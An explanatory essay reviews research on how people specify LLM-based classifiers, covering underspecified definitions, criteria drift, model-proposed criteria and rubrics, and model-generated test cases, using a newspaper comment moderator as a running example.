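# Suggested tests and borderline examples as aids to specifying AI classifiers

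## Why people struggle to say what a classifier should do

An AI classifier is a system that sorts items into categories, such as spam and not spam, or comments to keep and comments to remove. For a long time, building one meant collecting a large set of labelled examples and training a model on them. Large language models take instructions in ordinary prose, so a person can write a definition of what the classifier should catch, give it to a model and have a working classifier within minutes. The specification consists of this definition, any criteria (conditions that an item must or must not meet) and any labelled examples.

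Writing a good specification is hard, and researchers have built tools to help. Some propose criteria or test cases. Others find borderline cases, items whose category the current definition leaves open or makes hard to decide, and ask the person to classify them. What was going wrong beforehand largely determines whether this help produces a better specification or just a longer one that the person approved without much thought.

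### From a written definition to a filter

For each item, software gives the model a prompt containing the same definition, the item and an instruction to answer with one of the permitted labels. The model has not been trained for the task. The setup doesn't require it to report when the definition fails to cover an item. Because the instruction calls for a label, the model produces one anyway, using whatever it learned about the words in training.

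Suppose the moderator of a newspaper's comment section wants to filter out personal attacks and writes the instruction "Remove any comment that attacks another person." Three comments then come in.

- "Only an idiot would believe this article."
- "The finance minister is a coward and a liar."
- "You obviously didn't read past the headline, as usual."

The comment about idiots insults nobody by name, but a reader who has just praised the article may well feel it is aimed at them. The one about the minister attacks a named person who is not in the conversation, and many moderators would want to protect rude political criticism. The remark about the headline targets another commenter directly, but it is mild and concerns what the person did. The definition doesn't settle any of these cases. The model will still return "keep" or "remove" for each, and a moderator who looks only at the results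 can't tell that it guessed.

*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) describes how social scientists have long relied on codebooks, documents that define each label and give rules and examples for applying it. When people did the labelling, they asked awkward questions in the pilot rounds, such as whether labour strikes count as protests or how many people must be present, and the researcher had to decide. A language model will label the whole collection without prompting the researcher to make these decisions, which the paper calls "silent failure".

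A model can't always fall back on the common meaning of a word, because people may not share one. Halterman and Keith compared four established codebooks that define "protest". One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by the protesters, while another sets no minimum size and includes such violence. The codebooks also differ on whether online protests count. A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows therefore has different correct labels under different codebooks. None of the codebooks is wrong, because each serves a different research purpose. Definitions of "personal attack" surely vary at least as much.

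### Counting the mistakes

To find out how well the filter works, the moderator takes a batch of comments and judges each one by hand. Say that 40 of them are in scope, meaning that they belong to the category she wants to catch. The filter flags 60 comments, and 30 of those 60 are in scope. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are in scope: 30 out of 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of in-scope comments that the filter flags: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

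F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the lower of the two, so high recall does little to raise the score of a filter that flags almost everything if its precision is very low.

All these figures depend on the count of 40, which depends on the moderator. Suppose that 12 of the 30 comments flagged in error are insults to politicians, and that the filter missed no other such insults. If the moderator later decides that these insults count after all, 52 comments are in scope and 42 of the flags are right. Without any change to the filter, precision is now 0.70, recall about 0.81 and F1 0.75.

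### Undecided, unwritten or misread

When the filter gets the comment about the finance minister wrong, there are three possible explanations. The moderator may not have decided whether politicians count. She may have decided but not written the rule down. Or the rule may be in the prompt, but the model misapplies it.

Halterman and Keith make a coarser distinction, between errors that come from an incomplete definition and errors that come from misapplying a complete one. In their simulations, a more accurate model did not remove the bias caused by an incomplete definition. They consider only tasks where a complete codebook would give every document one correct label, and for those tasks it makes little difference whether a missing rule was undecided or just unwritten. It matters a lot to someone choosing a tool, because a moderator who hasn't decided on a rule needs cases to think about,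 while one who has decided but not written it down needs a reminder. If the model is misapplying an existing rule, adding more rules may not help at all.

Research on indecision predates the prompting of language models. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) used the term "concept evolution" for the way a person's idea of a category changes while they label examples. Later work on judging the output of language models calls a similar change "criteria drift". Nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. Their two sets of labels agreed 81.7% of the time on average, according to *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk that summarised the work. For six of the nine, the change was significant on a test of symmetry. Careless slips should move about as many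 pages into the category as out of it, so a lopsided shift suggests that the person had moved the category's boundary. The disagreement also limits what any score can mean, because a classifier that perfectly reproduced an average expert's first set of labels would have scored about 82% against the same expert's second set.

Kulesza and colleagues proposed letting people put off the decision. An ordinary labelling tool offers two categories, such as "cat" and "not cat". Their structured version let people sort items into groups within the categories, name the groups, for instance "lions" or "cat poster", and later move, merge or split them. The moderator could group every insult to a politician and decide how to label the group once she had seen enough of them. Amershi reports that people revised their labels significantly more often with the structured tool and labelled more consistently.

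People also leave some decisions out of their written instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each of their main prompts stated ten of a task's requirements, and they checked the output against all 20. In 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as a successful guess. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as including a reminder about visas if the trip crosses a border.

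Those conditional requirements are the closest in the experiment to a moderator's exceptions ("unless the target holds public office"), so the low figure is the most relevant here. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A filter that correctly guesses how the moderator wants politicians treated may therefore stop doing so after an update, even if her specification hasn't changed.

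Writing down every requirement can make models less likely to follow each one, as Yang and colleagues also found. The models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements stated together the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. These results call for some caution because the tasks involved writing text rather than sorting it, no users took part, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models can probably follow more requirements at once, but they cannot recover a decision about finance ministers that the moderator has not written down.

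That leaves misreading. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by swapping the definitions among the labels in three codebooks for political texts, so that the description of a march might appear under the label "rally". A model that works from the definitions would follow the swap, but Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, mostly did not.

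| Texts | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 10.75% | 55.80% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.87% | 20.93% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.24% | 30.25% |

Most of the remaining answers matched neither. After further training on human-labelled examples, the two small models that Mishra and colleagues tested kept the original label more often on all three datasets, but the training did not reliably make them follow the definitions. So a model can become more accurate on a standard test without following its definitions any more closely.

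This is a harsh test, because no moderator would define "personal attack" as something else altogether. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested swapped definitions, not redrawn boundaries. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than a 7-billion-parameter one. The result is still a reason for care, because a model has learned a great deal about what people usually call a personal attack, and that learning works against a house rule that departs from common usage.

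Some apparent misreadings result from faults in the text. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines the same codebook on political violence in Pakistan and finds a conflict in the entry for assassination. The definition requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification applies the label whenever "a body is found with bullet wounds". A model that follows the clarification will label unexplained killings as assassinations. Scoring counts these labels as the model's errors, even though they result from a contradiction in the codebook that nobody noticed.

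### How people fare on their own

Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to the moderator's situation, reported in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*. They asked 37 people without programming experience, most of them undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos on gun control had gone viral and to build a filter for the comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove". These were held-out labels, used only to score the classifiers. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order. With one tool, they labelled comments to train a conventional model, and the tool selected the comments whose classification was least certain, a technique known as active learning. With another, they wrote keyword rules. With the third, they described unwanted comments in prose, and GPT-4 sorted the comments.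 The tools gave light help, such as synonyms for a keyword or a rewording of a prompt, but participants had to work out for themselves what to filter.

Prompting performed best, with a final F1 0.141 higher than labelling and 0.105 higher than writing rules. Nearly all of the gain came from higher recall, and neither difference in precision was significant. Participants using prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes on average. After that they made fewer changes, and their scores levelled off.

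Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment to their filters and seldom narrowed their existing descriptions, which many found more tiring. In the moderator's example, this would mean trying to catch the 10 attacks the filter missed without restoring the 30 harmless comments it removed. One participant could not get the model to separate minor attacks on someone's character, such as calling a person a fool, from seriously harmful ones. Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let it through. The second failure looks like the model simply misread the prompt. The cause of the first is less clear, because the participant may not have said where "minor" ends, which would leave that boundary to the model.

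Wang and colleagues also asked participants which tool felt easiest. Those with only a gut feeling about what they wanted removed preferred labelling, even though it produced weaker filters. Those with a clear, general idea found prompts easiest, while rules suited those who wanted to block a particular topic or event. Participants showed no significant preference when they ranked the tools for use in real life.

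Wang's participants had a test set, but many people who prompt a model do not. They write a prompt, look at some results, and adjust the wording until the results look right. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) studied this habit in 20 participants, nearly all graduate students, who knew language models well but mostly had not used them to label data. Participants prompted GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale, aiming to match their own judgment. They all revised their prompts at least four times and only then labeled 50 tweets by hand. The researchers scored every version of each prompt against those labels.

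Average accuracy rose from 0.542 with the original prompt to 0.553 after four revisions. It rose for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. The participants still rated their satisfaction with the system at 6.35 out of 7. Most people revising a prompt have only their feeling of progress to go on, and that feeling is evidently a poor guide to whether the prompt has improved.

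The hand labels came last, so they reflect what participants wanted by the end of the session. The later prompts hardly improved, even though this timing should have favoured them. Wang and colleagues fixed the labels at the start, so participants who changed their minds along the way scored lower. If concepts shift as much as Kulesza and colleagues found, neither method is quite fair.

He and colleagues varied how many tweets participants saw per round and whether they could read the model's explanations for its labels. The groups were small, so the comparisons are only suggestive. Six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per round had improved by the end, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Two of the eight who read the explanations improved, compared with seven of the twelve who did not. Those who read the explanations also agreed more with one another when labelling by hand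 (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.333 against 0.193, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). He and colleagues suspect that the explanations led people to label tweets more as the model did.

In that comparison, the readers scored higher from their first prompt, 0.590 against 0.510. He and colleagues treat this as a head start from before the explanations could have had any effect, but the explanations could have contributed to it. If the readers had come round to the model's view by the time they wrote their labels at the end, those labels would raise the score of every prompt, including the first.

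He and colleagues also ran the participants' prompts through DSPy, a program that rewrites prompts automatically to raise their accuracy on labelled examples. It brought no consistent improvement with only about ten such examples per person. They advise labelling 50 to 100 items by hand before starting, and perhaps hiding those labels afterwards so that people are not bound by their early judgments. One participant said that it was hard to set the right rules, and two suggested that the system should write new ones for them.

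## Criteria proposed by a language model

Several systems now offer what those two participants asked for. The user describes the task, a language model drafts a list of criteria, and the user keeps, edits or deletes each one. Given a moderator's instruction to "Remove any comment that attacks another person", a model might propose separate rules for threats, slurs and insults to public figures. If she has never thought about public figures, the last rule raises a question she needs to answer. But she may also approve it just because it sounds sensible.

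Most research on proposed criteria concerns judging answers written by a language model, not sorting content such as comments. The two tasks are similar, since a check that passes or fails a chatbot's answer is a classifier whose category is "bad answer". But the moderator has only a one-sentence description to work from, while a developer who judges answers has usually written a detailed prompt saying what they should look like, which a second model can turn into criteria.

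### From a suggestion to a working check

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presented EvalGen, a tool for developers who run one prompt over many inputs and want to catch the bad outputs automatically. In the user study, for example, GPT-3.5 was prompted to pick up to three well-known entities from a tweet, write a sentence about each, and ignore hashtags.

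When the developer clicks a button, GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria in plain language, such as a length limit or a rule about tone. The developer can reword them, delete them or add others. Each criterion also has a setting for whether to check it with a short Python program, which suits a word count, or with another prompt to a language model, which suits something like tone. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, because any one of them may contain a bug or fail to match what the developer meant.

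While GPT-4 writes candidate checks and EvalGen runs them, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen chooses which outputs to show by estimating how likely each is to be bad. Failing a check that most outputs pass raises this estimate more than failing one that nearly all outputs fail. EvalGen alternates between outputs with high and low estimates so that the developer probably sees both good and bad ones. When the developer stops grading, EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with the grades, and a "report card" shows how well the whole set did.

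Three figures describe that agreement:

coverage = bad outputs that fail at least one check / all bad outputs

false failure rate = good outputs that fail at least one check / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

Outputs count as good or bad according to the developer's grades. Coverage is recall for bad outputs. Alignment is a harmonic mean like F1, but it replaces precision with the share of good outputs that pass.

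### Does it help to let a person choose?

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system from some of the same researchers. SPADE also generates criteria and checks, but nobody edits its criteria. In the first of two tasks, GPT-3.5 wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from their details and reviews. In the second, it extracted medical information from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient conversations and had to leave out personal details. Two of the researchers graded every output by hand.

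On the product task, EvalGen's checks had a coverage of 0.73 and SPADE's had 0.49, with a false failure rate of 0.39 for both. EvalGen's alignment was therefore

2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) ≈ 0.66

and SPADE's was 0.54. In other words, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE caught about 24, while each wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good ones. EvalGen did this with four checks, against SPADE's nine. On the medical task the two systems tied. Both had a coverage of 0.33 and a false failure rate of 0.10, which means that they caught 9 of the 27 bad outputs and missed 18. The only difference was that EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

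Shankar and colleagues attribute the result to people choosing the criteria, which kept out checks that nobody wanted, such as the test for neutral tone that SPADE had added to the medical task. That explanation is plausible, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the systems. To catch negative remarks about a product, SPADE wrote a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen asked a language model whether the description was positive throughout. Some of the gain probably comes from this better check for much the same criterion. The research team also set EvalGen's criteria itself, and two of its members supplied the grades, so the people choosing the criteria were well placed to know what would count as bad. SPADE had the advantage of receiving all the graded outputs, while EvalGen received only 16 per task.

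### Nine practitioners and their changing criteria

Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each on the tweet task. All nine had built products or services on language models. They had answered a Twitter post about the problem of checking automatic evaluators, so they were more alert to that problem than most users are.

Six participants asked for suggested criteria immediately, and a seventh asked after writing one criterion. The other two graded five to ten outputs before asking. All nine therefore worked from a list that GPT-4 had drafted, typically removing some criteria and adding one or two of their own. One participant was annoyed to receive seven criteria, but deleted a few and found that the rest covered everything. Another received suggestions such as response time, which no check could measure from the text of an output.

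Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, and one said they helped with writer's block. But six of the nine had read the suggestions before writing or grading anything, so there is no record of what they would have asked for unaided. Participants paid less attention to the settings that came with the criteria. They usually kept the suggested type of check, even in the rare cases where it made no sense, such as using a language model to count words.

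Participants then rated their agreement that the checks aligned with their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings ran from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this "criteria drift", and it took two forms.

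Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often outputs mixed proper nouns with other words, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice having given a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

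All nine participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags, but they meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted Nike left out of the output, while another wanted it included without the "#". Both received the same check, code that looked for the "#" character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. More grading could not fix this, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion. The first participant had to rewrite the criterion, and had discovered what it should be only after grading several outputs.

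The two participants who graded first thought that was the right order. While grading, one of them found rules that were not in the prompt, so a model that read only the prompt would have been unlikely to suggest them. A participant who had started with suggestions said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Those who graded first still kept refining their criteria afterwards.

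These results come from nine people and a model from early 2024. A current model would surely write better checks and be less likely to propose untestable criteria. But it could not settle the Nike question for a developer who has not decided.

### What later tools changed

EvalGen made it awkward for participants to change their criteria. Anyone who thought of a new criterion while grading had to wait for all the checks to finish and then start again, and only three of the nine participants reopened the tool to revise their criteria. Participants also gave each output a single thumbs up or down for all the criteria together. Three found it hard to keep them all in mind, and a thumbs down did not show which criterion an output had failed.

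Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, describe an IBM tool for writing and testing criteria together. A user writes a criterion, or takes one from a catalogue, along with the possible verdicts. The user then enters a few outputs and, optionally, the verdict expected for each. A language model judges the outputs, and the tool shows its verdicts next to the expected ones with a short explanation. If the verdicts differ, the user can reword the criterion and run it again. EvalAssist also has the model judge each output twice, with the possible verdicts listed in a different order, and flags any case where the answer changes. A change means that the verdict depended on something irrelevant, though it doesn't prove that the criterion is unclear.

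More than 700 people at IBM had used the tool when Ashktorab and colleagues wrote their paper. The researchers report that some users tailored a criterion too closely to a single example, while others wrote vague criteria and relied on the model to interpret the key concepts. Being able to test a criterion evidently doesn't stop people from writing a bad one, since a criterion that fits one example will pass a test on that example, and a vague criterion will pass as long as the model interprets it as the user does.

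*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tackles vagueness by having a model criticise the criteria. The tool helps people write rubrics for marking writing, which are tables of criteria with a description of each level of quality. The user describes the task, and a model can recommend criteria and draft the descriptions. It then scores the user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, whether the levels are distinct and whether the wording is descriptive. The user can ask why the rubric received its score, ask why it did not score higher, or request an improved version and adopt it with one click.

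In an experiment, 36 people, nearly all students, each wrote two rubrics, one for social media adverts and one for student speeches. The group using iRULER ended with an average score of 86.3 out of 100. A second group, which saw the scores for each part of the rubric of rubrics but could not ask about them, averaged 79.7. A third group, which saw only an overall score and a general comment, averaged 78.4. The second and third groups could also ask a chatbot for help.

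A language model produced these scores using the same rubric of rubrics that had guided the participants. A separate scoring method without that rubric also favoured iRULER, by about six points, but it too relied on a language model. In another part of the research, two experienced writing tutors checked the model's marks for essays and agreed with them closely, but nobody made the same check for rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a model's advice to write rubrics that a model rates more highly. Those rubrics may not come closer to what their writers wanted, because a well-organised rubric can still leave out what its writer cares about most.

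A small trial by Bai and colleagues bears more directly on that question. Six people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then revised it, 1.9 times on average. One noticed only when applying the rubric to a real text that the "organization" criterion was also leading the model to correct grammar, and decided to narrow it to structure. The process was tiring, however, and one participant said that judging the rubric and the essay together felt like having a split brain.

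### Discovery, or a reaction to the examples?

People who revise their criteria after seeing outputs may have discovered what they wanted all along, or they may have adapted to the outputs they saw. The examples from EvalGen seem to include both. A developer who first notices the problem of "#Nike" has found a gap in the rule, but one who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" because the model often falls short may have lowered the standard to match the model's output.

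Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, collected criteria from experts, lay people and language models in two stages. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers, and the ten lay people had received help with their diet or with maths. Each participant worked on three prompts, such as a request for breakfast advice or for a hint on an algebra problem. They wrote criteria for a good answer after reading only the prompt, then read three answers from language models and revised or added to their list. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two stages.

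The first lists of criteria differed sharply. For the breakfast question, one dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar, and at least 10% for both fibre and protein. A lay participant wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. One model's criterion required a detailed assessment of the added sugars and their possible impact, but whoever applies it must still decide how much sugar is too much. Szymanski and colleagues found that the models' criteria generally stayed close to the wording of the prompt and lacked this kind of specific knowledge.

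After reading the answers, the experts and lay participants often added criteria because something was missing or wrong, while the models tended to turn what they had read into requirements. One dietitian, for example, ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. For the algebra hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but one model added a criterion requiring a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. A model that reads a flawed answer before proposing criteria may therefore propose criteria that require the same flaw.

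The answers influenced people too. The dietitians wrote no criteria about how easy an answer was to understand when they had only the prompt, but they wrote an average of 4.2 after reading the answers. All three groups began asking for features that the answers already had, such as clear headings and an encouraging tone. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a response to those particular answers. They compare such a response to overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new.

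When several people arrive at the same new criterion, they may all have noticed an important rule, or they may all have been responding to the same well-formatted answer. The study can't separate these explanations, because everyone in a field read the same three answers to each prompt. Showing people different answers would help, because if two dietitians still came up with the same rule, it would be more likely to hold for answers neither had seen.

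Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs and, where time allows, return later to look for gaps. They would have models propose criteria only at the first stage. EvalGen's users, however, wished that they had looked at examples sooner. This may be because a dietitian has professional standards to write down in advance, whereas a developer with a new task, or a moderator with a vague sense of what an attack is, may have little to write until they see some cases. Szymanski and colleagues also used models from 2024 and a single, simple prompt to obtain the models' criteria, so the poor results may be partly due to how little guidance the models had.

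Sorting content carries a somewhat different risk. A moderator who draws her examples from a week when one scandal dominated the comments may end up with detailed rules about that scandal and none about anything else. She has no reason, though, to excuse personal attacks just because they are common.

### Proposals that nobody corrects

In EvalGen, a person could delete bad suggestions. Researchers have also tested proposed criteria with no one to correct them, to find out how much depends on that person. The information the model works from matters too. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes criteria based on the task itself, on outputs already produced, and on outside knowledge such as professional standards.

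In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested criteria that models derived from the task alone. The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs of answers to questions in areas such as coding, science and general chat, and the judge has to pick the answer that people preferred. Zhang and colleagues chose hard pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each question, two annotators each independently wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged the lists.

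They then ran each judge with no criteria, with criteria it had written itself, and with the human criteria. The results for five of the seven judges, as percentages of correct choices, were:

| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
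| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Guessing would score 50%, and some judges scored lower because the pairs were chosen to mislead them. Every judge did better with criteria it wrote itself, though often by only about three points. Human-written criteria raised the seven judges' scores by another 22 to 28 points. The judges were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the criteria. The models could not write good criteria themselves, though they could mostly apply them.

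Generating more criteria did not help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and asking models to refine their lists made almost no difference. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% using its own full list.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the proposed criteria with the human ones. Across five methods of generating criteria, the models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their proposals matched no human criterion. The method with the highest recovery started from general criteria that people had written. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily bad, since the annotators may have missed something too. But the accuracy figures suggest that the models' omissions were serious.

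One test question is, in effect, how much savings of 120,000 will grow to over 30 years, with no interest rate given. The human criteria require the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so they reward an answer that assumes 3% and penalise one that asks for the rate. Such omissions are a problem even when someone reviews the list, because a reviewer can quickly delete an irrelevant criterion but may not notice that one is missing. EvalGen's users added only one or two criteria each, which may not have been enough if the criteria suggested to them had similar gaps.

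The gap is probably larger on the hard pairs than it would be on everyday questions, and models released later in 2026 may have narrowed it. But the gain from human criteria was 26.7 points for the small GPT-4o-mini and 22.1 for the much stronger Gemini-3-Pro, so greater general ability had reduced the gap only slightly.

A language model can also make good criteria worse. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for systems that search the web and write long reports, so its criteria are again for judging answers. People wrote all 2,593 criteria for the test's 101 prompts, partly because the researchers feared that reviewers of machine-written criteria would anchor on them. In a side experiment, a language model rewrote each criterion, adding qualifiers and examples. The researchers then measured how well an automatic judge agreed with human graders on whether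 reports met the criteria, using an F1 score averaged over the possible verdicts.

After the criteria were rewritten, agreement on a simple met-or-not-met verdict fell from 0.72, 0.76 and 0.72 to 0.51, 0.56 and 0.53 for the three systems tested. Adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders were working from the original wording, as seems likely, the drop reflects how far the new wording departed from it. Someone using a tool that offers to "improve" a definition therefore faces a different risk from a missing rule, because the tool may slightly change the meaning of a rule they had already written correctly.

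### A better result for moderation policies

The most favourable evidence comes from content moderation. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Policy Research, a system that writes a moderation policy from a short definition and web search. A language model reads the current draft and writes search queries about unclear boundaries and common edge cases. It turns the results into short rules, each with a condition and a decision, then removes weak or repeated rules and resolves conflicts. It groups the remaining rules into sections and uses these to decide what to search for in the next round.

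Wu and colleagues judged each policy by giving it to a fixed model and measuring how well that model sorted content. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On a public set of texts from OpenAI covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, replacing the short definitions with the full policies raised the average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen. Giving the models six randomly chosen examples for each category did worse than the definition alone, averaging 0.707 for Llama and 0.741 for Qwen. Policies written by OpenAI's general research tool from the same definitions scored 0.776 for Llama and 0.800 for Qwen.

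These gains are modest, and no expert policy took part in that test. A second test used advertisements with text and an image, for which experts had already written a full policy. The researchers replaced one section at a time and left the others in place. The F1 scores, with one answer from the model per advert, were:

| Section on | Removed | One sentence | Machine-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
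| Misrepresentation | 0.714 | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Financial claims | 0.500 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative content | 0.793 | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Offensive content | 0.714 | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

The machine-written section performed within about 0.01 of the expert one for both misrepresentation and exploitative content. The misrepresentation result means little, because deleting the section lowered performance by only 0.026. The clear success was exploitative content, where the machine-written section achieved about nine-tenths of the expert section's 0.127 gain. It achieved two-fifths of the expert section's gain for offensive content and less than a third for financial claims.

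Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result on financial claims to the organisation's own compliance language and detailed disclaimer rules, which are hard to find on the open web. Public guidance covers exploitative content better. That explanation would also account for some of the contrast with RubricBench, where the models had no search tool and each question needed its own list of criteria. The two tests differ in too many other ways to compare directly. For example, one used pairs chosen to be hard, while the other used whole policies.

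The moderator could expect something similar. A web search would turn up plenty of sensible rules about threats, slurs and harassment that she might find useful. It would also turn up other newspapers' practices on insults to politicians, and a model could easily write the most common one into her policy. If her own paper takes a different view, she will have to notice that the rule is wrong for her, even though it is clearly written.

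## Test cases proposed by a language model

A test case pairs an input, such as a comment, with the output the classifier should give. Even when a language model proposes the comment, a moderator has to decide what should happen to it. This makes it harder for the moderator to approve a sensible-sounding rule without picturing any comment it would remove.

Suppose someone defines a comment filter with only the instruction "Remove any comment that attacks another person." A language model proposes the test comment "Congratulations to the finance minister on another year of achieving nothing", and the filter removes it. She may know at once that sarcasm about a minister's record should stay up, and so discover a rule she never wrote down. Or she may hesitate because she has never decided whether such a comment is an attack. Either reaction tells her something that rereading the definition might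 not have, but she learns nothing if she simply agrees with whatever the filter did.

Most tools that propose tests borrow from software engineering, and most of their user studies count failures (inputs that the classifier gets wrong). Finding more failures doesn't necessarily improve the specification, because a tester could collect 50 that all break one well-understood rule, whereas a single comment could require her to write a new rule.

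### From templates to tests that adapt

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, which gives the tester a grid to fill in. The rows are abilities that most language tasks need, such as handling negation, typos or people's names. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in one direction or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

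Testers can turn a sentence like "I didn't love the food" into hundreds of variations by writing a template with blanks. A small language model suggests words for the blanks, but people still think of the tests. In tests made this way, three commercial sentiment classifiers failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Nobody would dispute the right answer for that sentence, so the test exposes a fault in the classifier without changing the definition of "positive".

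In the CheckList user study, 18 people with training in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the templates. They wrote an average of 5.8, 10.2 and 13.5 tests respectively, and those with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as the unaided group. The unaided group covered an average of 3.2 abilities, compared with 7.5 for the group with only the list and 7.8 for the group with both. The short list therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in abilities covered, while the templates mostly increased the number of examples per test, from 5 to 198.

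*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, a tool that uses a language model to write tests. AdaTest starts with a few tests on one topic, such as statements about immigration. It puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3 and tends to place those the classifier did worst on last, where they influence the output most. GPT-3 writes dozens of similar tests, AdaTest runs them through the classifier, and the tester reviews the few most likely failures. AdaTest uses the tests she accepts in later prompts.

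Repeating this loop moves the tests steadily closer to making the classifier fail, a process called hill-climbing. One tester began with "This is not good", which the sentiment classifier correctly gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Over several rounds, the tester accepted suggestions about pizza and then escargot, for which the classifier gave probabilities of 0.28 and 0.6. It gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a probability of 0.94.

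In eight-minute sessions, ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with a web version of CheckList. In a second study, 24 people in the US with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for acceptable political comments that Perspective, a toxicity classifier used for moderation, wrongly flagged. They tested opinions from each side, first writing their own comments for five minutes and then using AdaTest for ten. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Participants always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

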